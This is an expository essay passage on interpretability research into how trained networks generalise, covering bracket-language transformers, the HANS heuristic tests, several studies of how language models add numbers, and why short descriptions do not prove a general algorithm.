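| Layers | Behaviour on the 1,000 new strings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61 networks followed the counting rule perfectly, 18 went by the first symbol, and none learned the nesting rule |
| 2 | None followed the counting rule perfectly, 15 scored at least 90%, and only 2% scored below 20% |
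| 3 | 20 scored below 10%, including 5 that followed the counting rule perfectly, 13 scored at least 90%, and the others varied widely |

The result also depended on weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks a network's weights so that useless ones fade away. It pushed networks with one or three layers towards the counting rule, but those with two layers towards the nesting rule. At the strongest setting, every two-layer network ended up closer to the nesting rule.

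Li and colleagues found that scores on the new strings also depended on chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training strings had the same accuracy on familiar strings, but in the most extreme cases their scores on the new strings differed by more than 90 percentage points. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference.

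They also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. All the LSTMs scored above 60% on the new strings, so none learned the counting rule. Since the training task was the same, neither the training strings nor the length of the rules determines which rule a network learns. Even if training favours simple rules, which rule counts as simple seems to depend on the network.

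### Networks that fall back on the first symbol

Eighteen networks judged new strings by their first symbol, labelling a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. Li and colleagues had trained all 18 with one layer and no weight decay. They made up 60% of the 30 networks with those settings.

Judging by the first symbol alone would not work on familiar strings. Every true string (one that satisfies both rules) begins with an opening bracket, but so do about half of the false strings. The first symbol would therefore give the right answer only about 75% of the time, and these networks scored at least 99%.

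On the new strings, the networks scored about 55%, because about 55% of those strings begin with a closing bracket. The counting rule matches almost all of their answers on familiar strings but only about 45% on the new ones, where the nesting rule matches about 55%. Checking both rules on thousands of familiar strings would not have shown that neither describes the networks on the new ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is a circuit left over from early in training, which they call a vestigial circuit. On this hypothesis, a network first learns to answer based on the first symbol, because that is an easy way to get most answers right. It later learns a better rule and suppresses the old circuit on familiar strings, but nothing in training makes it suppress the circuit on new kinds of strings. More generally, we can call a mechanism dormant if it has no detectable effect on the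 covered inputs but can still have one on new inputs.

Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence. Weight decay tends to remove parts that a network no longer needs, and the first-symbol behaviour never appeared in networks trained with it. Many one-layer networks that ended with the counting rule also seem to have passed through a first-symbol phase. At the five points in training where the researchers had saved copies of the networks, one-layer networks that scored about 55% almost always relied on the first symbol. Between those points, the researchers had only the scores, and another rule could produce the same score by coincidence.

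They did not isolate the leftover circuit, and a simpler account also fits the answers. Suppose a network labels a string true only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket. This rule is correct on every familiar string, because every familiar string with equal counts begins with an opening bracket. The new strings all have equal counts, so the first symbol alone determines the answer. A network that followed this rule would not need to suppress anything on familiar strings.

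Under both accounts, the check on the first symbol does not change any answer on the familiar strings, so a researcher who wants the shortest description will leave it out. An algorithm that searches for the smallest circuit that performs the task would probably delete it too, which is one way a simplified network can stop matching the original.

Such a hidden part corrects the answers in the hypothetical network that steps up to the next prime, but in the 18 bracket networks it produces behaviour that follows neither rule. We cannot tell from the covered outputs whether a network has a hidden part or, if it does, which of these effects to expect.

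### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues found some warning signs inside the network of how it would behave on unfamiliar strings. Using only familiar strings, they examined attention at the end of the string, where the network produces its answer. They checked whether any attention head distinguished the positions that break the nesting rule. In `()))`, these are the third and fourth positions, where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones.

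A head tracks violations in a string if it pays more attention to every position with a violation than to any other position, or less attention to every one of them than to any other. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. They predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule on new strings.

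No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the new strings. But about a third of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head. A hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a network favours the nesting rule, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

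Li and colleagues compared this method with a prediction based only on the training settings, such as depth and weight decay. They measured how often each method ranked a nesting network above a non-nesting one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. They also tried a statistical model that used 15 general measurements of attention on familiar strings, none of which referred to nesting.

| Information used | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with new training settings |
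|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 85% | 73% |
| General measurements of attention | 88% | 75% |
| Training settings only | 95% | 54% |

If researchers have already tested similar networks trained with the same settings, they can predict the rule a network follows more accurately from those settings than from its attention. Examining the network's internals becomes worthwhile when the settings are new, because predictions from the settings are then little better than chance.

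This improves on inferring generality from a short explanation, since it uses only familiar inputs to predict what a network does on unfamiliar ones. But the researchers still had to test some unfamiliar inputs, because they needed the results on the 1,000 new strings to find out that hierarchical heads predict anything. They also knew in advance which two rules to tell apart, and they had hundreds of networks to compare. Researchers studying a single large language model usually have neither advantage.

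### A pattern can predict a rule without producing it

Li and colleagues tested whether these networks use hierarchical heads to apply the nesting rule. They used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes, and forced all the attention heads to spread their attention evenly over the string. If a network applies the nesting rule by tracking violations, its score on the new strings should fall.

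Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting rule. Sign-matching heads do so only when the whole string has more closing brackets than opening ones, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Ablation lowered the score in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads indicate that a network follows the nesting rule, yet they seem to make it follow the rule less well.

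This reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behavior on the new strings. When they classify heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either kind tends to lower the score. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones, which may be one reason for the difference.

Ablating the attention patterns by spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A researcher who tested only familiar strings would conclude that these attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks have backup circuits that can take over on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones. They therefore regard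 an ablation with no effect as weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

They repeated the study with 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct question begins with "does", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A network that moves the first auxiliary would begin with "doesn't". The two rules gave the same answer on all the training sentences. Again, an attention pattern on familiar sentences helped predict which rule a network would use on new ones, and ranking pairs of networks by this pattern gave the correct order 76% of the time. But disabling the heads with this pattern changed the score on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the reversal in the bracket networks is possible but not shown to be typical.

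The two bracket studies support different kinds of prediction. Gao and colleagues understood how one circuit works and could predict which specific inputs would make it fail. Li and colleagues could predict which rule a network would probably follow, but they didn't know how it applies that rule. Neither prediction depended on the explanation being short.

### Word overlap in language tests

An older example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks used a lexical-overlap heuristic, which assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. The heuristic wrongly predicts that "The pilot was called by the nurse" implies "The pilot called the nurse". In a standard training set, they found 2,158 examples that support the heuristic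 and only 261 that contradict it. They built a test set called HANS, in which this heuristic and two narrower versions of it fail on half the examples. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on the standard test but 0% on HANS examples like the one about the pilot. Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data largely fixed the problem. Some later models did well without such additions. DeBERTa-v3-Base, trained on the same standard data, scored 98.5% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, according to *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023). Models that learned the task from a few examples in a prompt did less well. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, found that an early version of GPT-4 was right on 97% of HANS examples where the heuristic gives the correct answer,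 but on only 64% of those where it fails. When prompted to reason through the sentence structure before answering, it was right on only 58% of the examples where the heuristic fails.

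## Addition by structured lookup tables in language models

In the bracket and word-overlap examples, networks relied on short rules that failed on new inputs. Inferring a general algorithm seems safer for addition, because there are far too many sums for anyone to memorise. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) used this observation to argue against the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a person in a room who answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions, without understanding Chinese, and concluded that correct behaviour doesn't imply understanding.

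Levesque replaces Chinese with arithmetic. A person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. One imaginable book stores every answer. The first number gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and so on down to the twentieth, where the person finds the sum and copies it out. This person would get every sum right without adding anything. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. A partial book would not help, because even one with 10²⁰ entries would almost never include a list chosen at random.

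A second book, about as long as a pamphlet, could contain a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque holds that anyone who memorises this book has learned to add. He argues that no table can hold all the answers, so a procedure that gets them right has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that we would call any such procedure addition.

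This argument excludes only tables with a separate entry for every input, and only if the answers are right across the whole enormous domain. Neither condition helps much with language models. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, has about 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they hold at most 128 billion bits, which is plenty for a complete table of short sums:

| Both numbers between | Pairs | Bits for a complete table |
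|---|---|---|
| 0 and 99 | 10,000 | 76,000 |
| 0 and 999 | 1 million | 11 million |
| 0 and 9,999 | 100 million | 1.4 billion |
| 0 and 99,999 | 10 billion | 176 billion |

The size argument therefore does not apply to this model until the numbers reach five digits, and the studies of addition described below go no higher than 1,000. Levesque accepts the point for small domains. If the task were to add just two ten-digit numbers, and somebody looked up the answer in a single step, he would not say that this person knew how to add.

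### The same table with and without a loop

A structured lookup table can be small enough to exist and still fall short of a general algorithm. The sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 199 possible values, so an entry takes log₂ 199, or about 7.64 bits, and all 10,000 entries take about 76,000. A digit table does the same work with far fewer entries. For each pair of digits and each incoming carry of 0 or 1, it gives a result from 0 to 19. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits each, for a total of about 860 bits. (Levesque's table has only 100 entries, because he adds the carry with another lookup.)

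The description must also include instructions for using the table. The procedure starts at the rightmost digits with a carry of 0. At each place, it looks up the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the result, keeps the rest as the new carry, and moves one place to the left. These steps might take another 100 bits in the 32-symbol language used for the prime formula, which would bring the description to about 960 bits, roughly an eightieth of the size of the complete table.

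The instructions must also state when to stop. Continuing until both numbers run out of digits gives the method children learn at school, which works for numbers of any length. If the instructions stop after two digits, the method works only for numbers up to 99. For 123 + 456, the school method gives 579 and the shortened one gives 79. The two methods give the same answers for all 10,000 pairs of numbers up to 99, and their descriptions differ by only one or two symbols, or 5 to 10 bits. Comparing the lengths of the descriptions therefore gives a researcher almost no basis for choosing between them. Similarly, the Collatz networks usually did the arithmetic correctly but repeated it the wrong number of times.

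A large table can be part of a general algorithm. Levesque describes a book that handles digits two at a time with a 100 × 100 table, which he counts as addition in base 100. With a carry included, such a table has 20,000 entries and takes about 153,000 bits, but a loop that uses it can add numbers of any length. Levesque therefore judges a method by whether it gives "a general competence", not by the size of its table. He admits that his pamphlet strictly covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and that he calls it addition as a courtesy because anyone could easily adapt it to other lists.

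Excusing the two-digit limit makes sense for a book, because a reader can change "after two digits" to "until the digits run out". It is harder to justify for a trained network. A small change to our description of the network doesn't tell us how much the parameters would have to change, and the network gives the wrong answer until somebody changes them.

### Heuristic neurons in four models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how language models do arithmetic. They studied the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on it. The prompts were bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =". For Llama 3 8B, the numbers and answers lay between 0 and 1,000, because the model's tokenizer encodes each of these numbers as a single token.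 The digits of 226 are therefore not separate inputs, and the network would have to recover them before it could use the school method.

Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit by activation patching. They ran the network on one problem, replaced the output of one component with its output on another problem, and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads carry information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. MLP layers process each position separately and contain most of a transformer's neurons. When the researchers held everything outside the circuit at average values, the circuit retained 96% of the full network's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

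About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness, and most of them responded to patterns that people can recognise. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the number tokens in that range. Others respond, for example, when a number is even. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into such types by checking whether the problems that activate a neuron overlap enough with those that fit the pattern. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator.

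Together, such neurons could produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, suppose that one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results from 140 to 165, and a third for results ending in 8. The correct answer, 158, is the only number that all three make more likely, although none of them can subtract. Nikankin and colleagues call such a combination a "bag of heuristics".

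They tested the idea by disabling neurons. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Each answer depends on several types, so the remaining types can often still produce the correct one. They also disabled neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem, which reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons that didn't match. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The heuristics developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

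These results are evidence against a store with a separate entry for each problem. Damage to one such entry would leave all the other answers intact, but each neuron here contributes to many problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. The neurons alone are not enough to rule out a robust algorithm, because parts that are each inadequate can combine into an exact procedure. Neither a digit table nor a neuron for results from 150 to 180 can add long numbers by itself, yet a digit table can be part of a procedure that adds them exactly.

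Some of this evidence comes from the models' errors. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but together these neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less. An exact procedure would not fail because its neurons raised that score too little. The researchers note that they chose the heuristic types themselves, and that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

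### Last digits and approximate size in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers using two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other uses a lookup table to find its last digit. The researchers used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, whose units are called features. The lookup table consists of features that each respond to particular last digits. For example, one becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

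For 36 + 59, the table of last digits leaves twenty candidates between 0 and 198 (5, 15, 25, ..., 195). An estimate that is off by less than 5 leaves only 95. This procedure needs no explicit carry. But the estimate has to use more than the tens digits, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95.

A table of last digits has 100 entries of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits each, for a total of about 330 bits. It is shorter than the digit table with carries, but the procedure as a whole is harder to extend to longer numbers. The estimate must be accurate to within 5 on a scale of 200 for two-digit numbers, and to within 5 on a scale of 20 billion for ten-digit numbers. Making an estimate that accurate would require nearly all of the addition. The school method avoids this problem because every column is equally easy to add.

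### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models do run a definite algorithm to add. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They focused their detailed analysis on GPT-J because its MLP layers are simpler.

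They found that the network represents a number a as a position on several circles and one straight line. The circles have periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and each circle contributes two coordinates:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

The number itself is the straight component, which brings the total to nine coordinates. A single circle combined with a line would trace a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

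Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on each circle. On the circle of period 10, 36 sits at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at five tenths, so the last digit of the answer is 5. On the circle of period 100, 36 hundredths and 59 hundredths of a turn add up to 95 hundredths, so the last two digits are 95. Researchers had earlier found this "Clock" algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.

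To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the nine-coordinate approximation of a different number. They then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the actual state. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Removing the helix directions damaged performance about as much as removing the whole state.

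In their account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons are enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted combinations of waves and straight lines, the network kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the actual inputs.

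The formula covers a limited range. GPT-J's number representations jump abruptly at 100 along the main direction in which they vary, and Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the network represents three-digit numbers differently. The periods of all four circles divide 100, so 21 and 121 occupy the same position on every circle. For a sum such as 62 + 59, the network needs the straight component or something else to distinguish 121 from 21.

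This process also starts with a lookup table. GPT-J receives 36 as one token, not as the digits 3 and 6, so the position of 36 at six tenths of the way around a circle must ultimately come from that token's own parameters. The helix is a short description of a hundred such entries. It fits because numbers are regular, and it would fit equally well whether the later layers computed sums from it or looked them up.

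### Where the accounts meet

Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and many of their findings are compatible. A wave of period 10 is high for sums with certain last digits, so a neuron that responds to its peak looks like a heuristic for numbers with those last digits. A wave of period 100 is high over a continuous stretch of numbers, so a neuron that responds to its peak looks like a heuristic for a range of results. The pathways for last digits and size in Claude 3.5 Haiku would also fit this explanation, with the circle of period 10 giving the last digit, and the circle with the longer period and the line giving the size.

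But the helix's circles alone can't account for a neuron that responds only to results from 150 to 180, because a wave of period 100 that peaks in that range also peaks between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as part of a more complex mechanism. The helix also did worse on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation than a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may use additional structure for these tasks, and that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use for addition.

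The most important disagreement is about how the network creates the new helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this computation. If the MLP layers calculate these products, the network adds angles by a rule. But if each neuron covers a patch of possible inputs, and the patches together reproduce the right values, then the central step of the Clock is a structured table. Both possibilities are consistent with the input and output helices.

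*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes what it calls an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which handles both ordinary sums and questions about days and months. To find the month six months after August, the network converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Different neurons in the module handle different circles, some for remainders after division by 2 and others for remainders after division by 5 or 10.

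Because the tasks share machinery, the model probably doesn't have a separate table for each one, which the shortness of a description of the sums alone could not have shown. But several tasks could still share one table. Goodfire had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to change the model's answers, so it calls its account compelling but incomplete.

### Comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres

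*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, June 2026) explicitly defines "heuristic", which helps with the dispute over addition. The study tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", using units of length and mass and numbers from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

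They define a heuristic as a comparison rule, based on simple cues, that disagrees with the correct rule for at least one pair of quantities. "Choose the larger number" is a heuristic because it wrongly picks 110 cm. Whether a rule counts as a heuristic depends on the domain. Addition that stops after two digits is exact for numbers up to 99 but becomes a heuristic in this sense once the domain includes 100.

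The correct answer depends on the quantity margin, which is the difference between the logarithms of the numbers plus the difference between the logarithms of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is larger. All seven models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and became much less accurate as it approached zero.

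Sasaki and colleagues then used simple linear formulas to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the formulas explained the following shares of the variation in new examples. A comparison is close if its margin is at most 0.2 in either direction, which means the larger quantity is less than about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
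|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| Exact difference between the numbers and between the units | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

In close comparisons, the crude cues predict the model's preferences far better than the margin that determines the right answer. This and the errors are good evidence that the model does not simply convert both quantities to a common unit and compare them.

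The researchers also found directions inside the network that correspond to the two differences, swapped in values from other questions, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. This worked better than the same test with two quantities on a common scale, which is some evidence about the order of the calculation. However, the test can't show that the model is inexact, because the researchers predicted the new answers from the sum of the two differences, which is the exact margin. A model that subtracted the logarithms of the numbers, subtracted those of the units and added the results would pass the test and never make a mistake.

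Sasaki and colleagues write that their methods and findings do not "uniquely identify the computational mechanism", and that the heuristics are a simpler, high-level account of it. Their results apply to models that answer immediately. In the sample outputs they examined, a version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly and correctly.

### Why a correct table of sums always compresses

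Because addition is regular, the sums produced by a good network have a short description however the network produces them. Llama 3.1 8B got about 200 of the 10,000 sums wrong. A two-part code for its answers consists of the school method, which takes about 960 bits, and a list of errors. Each error takes about 13 bits to identify and 8 to correct, assuming that the wrong answers also lie between 0 and 198. The total is about 5,100 bits, compared with 76,000 for the full table. GPT-J made about 1,950 errors, so its code takes about 42,000 bits, which is still little more than half the length of the table.

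The code gets shorter as the network's answers get more accurate, but a network that stored 10,000 separate sums and made the same errors would have the same code. As with the forty stored primes, the short description doesn't show whether a network applies a general rule or stores its results. Researchers learned more by disabling neurons, because the resulting errors show which answers share a mechanism. But a table of digit sums that stops after two places would still fail at 100, even though many answers would share its parts.

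Recalling arbitrary facts is different from addition. In the *Fact Finding* posts (2023), a Google DeepMind team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not fully explain how these layers find the answer. They argue that there may be no further explanation to find in a task of pure memorisation, because known examples don't help with new ones, except by showing which answers are common, and so the network has no useful general properties to represent on the way to its answer.

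Suppose that each of the 1,500 athletes plays one of three equally common sports, and that names don't help predict which. A table of each athlete's sport takes 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits, and it almost certainly can't be shortened by much. Fewer than one in a thousand such tables can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few shorter descriptions for each table to have its own. The complete table of sums is more than thirty times as long, but it can be compressed to less than half the length of the athlete table.

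A network that reproduces an incompressible table must store the table's information, because no shorter rule could generate the entries. If the table is compressible, the network might store the rule, the entries or something in between, and reproducing the table does not show which.

The team at Google DeepMind points out that a lookup table can describe any neuron with a finite set of inputs. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and a list of all such values describes it completely. A list can also describe a neuron that helps with addition, but there may be a better description, such as that the neuron responds more strongly to sums ending in 5. For unrelated facts, the list is the only description available.

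Many tasks combine a general rule with memorised exceptions. To form English plurals, a network can add "s" to most nouns but has to memorise exceptions such as "children". The two-part code also consists of a rule followed by a list. Here the list is part of the task, so a network that has learned only the rule cannot form all English plurals correctly.

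## General rules that need long descriptions

A complete rule may have to contain a long list, as English plurals show. Anyone who treats shortness as a sign of generality may therefore also reject a general algorithm because its description is long. The calendar gives a small example.

### The leap-year rule

In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. The shorter rule "divisible by 4" is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900 and 2100.

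In the 32-symbol language used for the prime formula, the short rule is n%4=0, where % gives the remainder after division. It takes six symbols, including the end mark, or 30 bits. The Gregorian rule needs two more clauses and takes about 24 symbols, or 120 bits. Both rules are correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a researcher who chooses the shortest rule that fits those years will choose the wrong one.

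Adding 1900 and 2100 to the covered years does not change that choice. Each exception takes 8 bits to identify one year among 201, and the correct answer needs no extra bits because it is the opposite of what the short rule gives. The short rule and its two exceptions therefore take 46 bits, still far fewer than the Gregorian rule's 120. The list grows by three exceptions every 400 years. If the covered years start in 1600, the Gregorian rule becomes the shorter description only when they reach 2700, the ninth exception.

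"Divisible by 4" is a general algorithm for finding leap years in the older Julian calendar, which adds about three leap days too many every 400 years. The same 30 bits are a complete rule when the target function is the Julian calendar but a heuristic when it is the Gregorian calendar, and both calendars give the same answers from 1901 to 2099.

### Fixed costs

A program's description stays the same length however many inputs we check, while a table gets longer with every entry. A program of C bits is therefore shorter than a table of n entries with b bits each only when nb is greater than C.

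Suppose a description language has no plus sign, so a program for addition has to spell out the column method and takes 1,000 bits. The sum of two digits has 19 possible values, so a table of all 100 single-digit sums takes 100 × log₂ 19, or about 425 bits. The table is less than half as long as the program, even though the program can add numbers of any length. A table for the numbers 0 to 13 takes about 930 bits and is still shorter than the program. A table for the numbers 0 to 14 takes about 1,090 bits, so the program becomes the shorter description, although it is no more general than before.

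The fixed length of the rule's description also depends on the language. The 32-symbol language has a plus sign, so a + b with an end mark takes 20 bits rather than 1,000. That difference hardly matters when the table takes a billion bits, but it determines whether the rule or the table is shorter when the table takes 425 bits.

### Special cases in a sorting program

Programmers often accept a longer description to make a program faster. For example, Tim Peters (tim_one), who designed the Python sorting algorithm Timsort, explained the core of the method in one sentence in *python/dist/src/Objects listsort.txt* (2002). The program goes through a list from left to right, finds runs (stretches that are already in order), and merges them. "Everything else is complication for speed," he added, and for some savings in memory.

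Some of the details are still essential, because the program has to sort items stably, which means that items that compare as equal keep their original order.

| Special case | What would happen without it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The program reverses a descending run only if it contains no equal items | Reversal would swap equal items | Correctness |
| It merges only neighbouring runs | An item could move past an equal item in the run between them | Correctness |
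| If a comparison fails with an error during a merge, it copies the remaining items back | The list could contain duplicates | Correctness |
| It sorts lists of fewer than 64 items by a simpler method | The same result, usually more slowly | Speed |
| It extends short runs to a minimum length | The same result, usually more slowly | Speed |
| When one run supplies many items in a row, it searches ahead and moves a whole block | The same result, more slowly on partly ordered lists | Speed |

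The program keeps the lengths of the waiting runs within certain limits, mainly so that merges stay balanced. The limits also stop the program from running out of slots for waiting runs, since it has a fixed number of them.

The minimum run length shows how a constant can depend on the inputs the programmer happens to test. Peters at first used 32. On a random list of 2,112 items, this produces 66 runs and ends with an inefficient merge of 2,048 items with 64. A minimum of 33 produces 64 runs, which merge evenly. He noticed the problem late because his test program used only list lengths that are powers of two. The program sorts correctly with either value, and the choice affects only its speed.

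A researcher could delete the cases that serve only speed and still have a general algorithm. The target function determines which cases these are. For example, when the items are plain whole numbers, equal items are indistinguishable, so stability doesn't matter and the first two cases in the table are unnecessary.

A method can also need a long list of cases even when the task does not. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997) gives a proof that also yields a colouring procedure, whose running time grows with the square of the map's size. The procedure relies on a list of 633 configurations, and the proof uses 32 further rules to show that the list is complete. If a configuration were missing, the procedure might get stuck on some map. A very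 short program without this list can also colour every map correctly by trying all possible colourings until one works, but it could need up to 4¹⁰⁰ attempts for a map with 100 regions.

### A network that adds modulo 113

Trained networks can also carry out a general algorithm in a form that takes a long time to describe. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, returning the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 50, which sum to 150, the answer is 37. Each input is a whole number from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them.

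The network uses the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. It works as follows:

1. The network looks up the position of each input on five circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the positions to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle, 2πk(a + b)/113. This uses the cosine identity that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected in GPT-J, together with its counterpart sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
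3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up the cosines from the five circles and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

With exact arithmetic, a single circle would be enough. But for 100 + 50, the wrong candidate 29 scores 0.998 on the circle with frequency 14, where the correct answer, 37, scores 1. On the circle with frequency 35, 29 scores −0.990. If all five circles have equal weight, 29 gets a total of about 1.4 and 37 gets 5. The extra frequencies give the network a larger margin for error.

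Nanda and colleagues checked the account by editing the network's outputs. The loss, which measures prediction error, fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five frequencies and rose considerably when they removed any one of the five.

### General on 12,769 pairs

Nanda and colleagues tested the network on all of the roughly 8,900 pairs they had not used in training, and the average loss was 0.00000024. The loss on a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If the network assigned a higher probability to a wrong answer, the right answer's probability would be at most one half and the loss at least 0.69. A single such error would make the average at least 0.00007, hundreds of times the measured value, so the network got every test pair right. It also got every training pair right.

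The formula places 113 at the same position as 0, but the network cannot represent 113. Each number from 0 to 112 has its own input slot and its own row of 128 weights, and there is no slot for any other number. A user could enter 0 instead of 113, but the user would then be doing part of the arithmetic. The explanation therefore covers inputs that the network cannot receive, and for those inputs the network has no behaviour that the explanation could match.

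The rows of weights are a structured lookup table. Nanda and colleagues also describe each attention head's scores as a lookup table over the 113 numbers, and a simple wave closely fits those scores. The network's general algorithm therefore relies partly on tables, just as the school method of addition relies on a table of digit sums.

### How many constants the explanation needs

The length of a description of this network depends heavily on how much of it the description covers.

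| Description | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| The formula (a + b) % 113 | 50 bits |
| The trigonometric algorithm with its five frequencies | A few hundred bits |
| A table of all 12,769 answers, at log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits each | 87,000 bits |
| Every weight in the network, at 32 bits each | 7.2 million bits |

The network has about 227,000 weights, and writing them all down takes more than 80 times as many bits as the table. The network did not memorise every answer, although a researcher who knew only these two lengths might conclude that it had room to do so and probably had.

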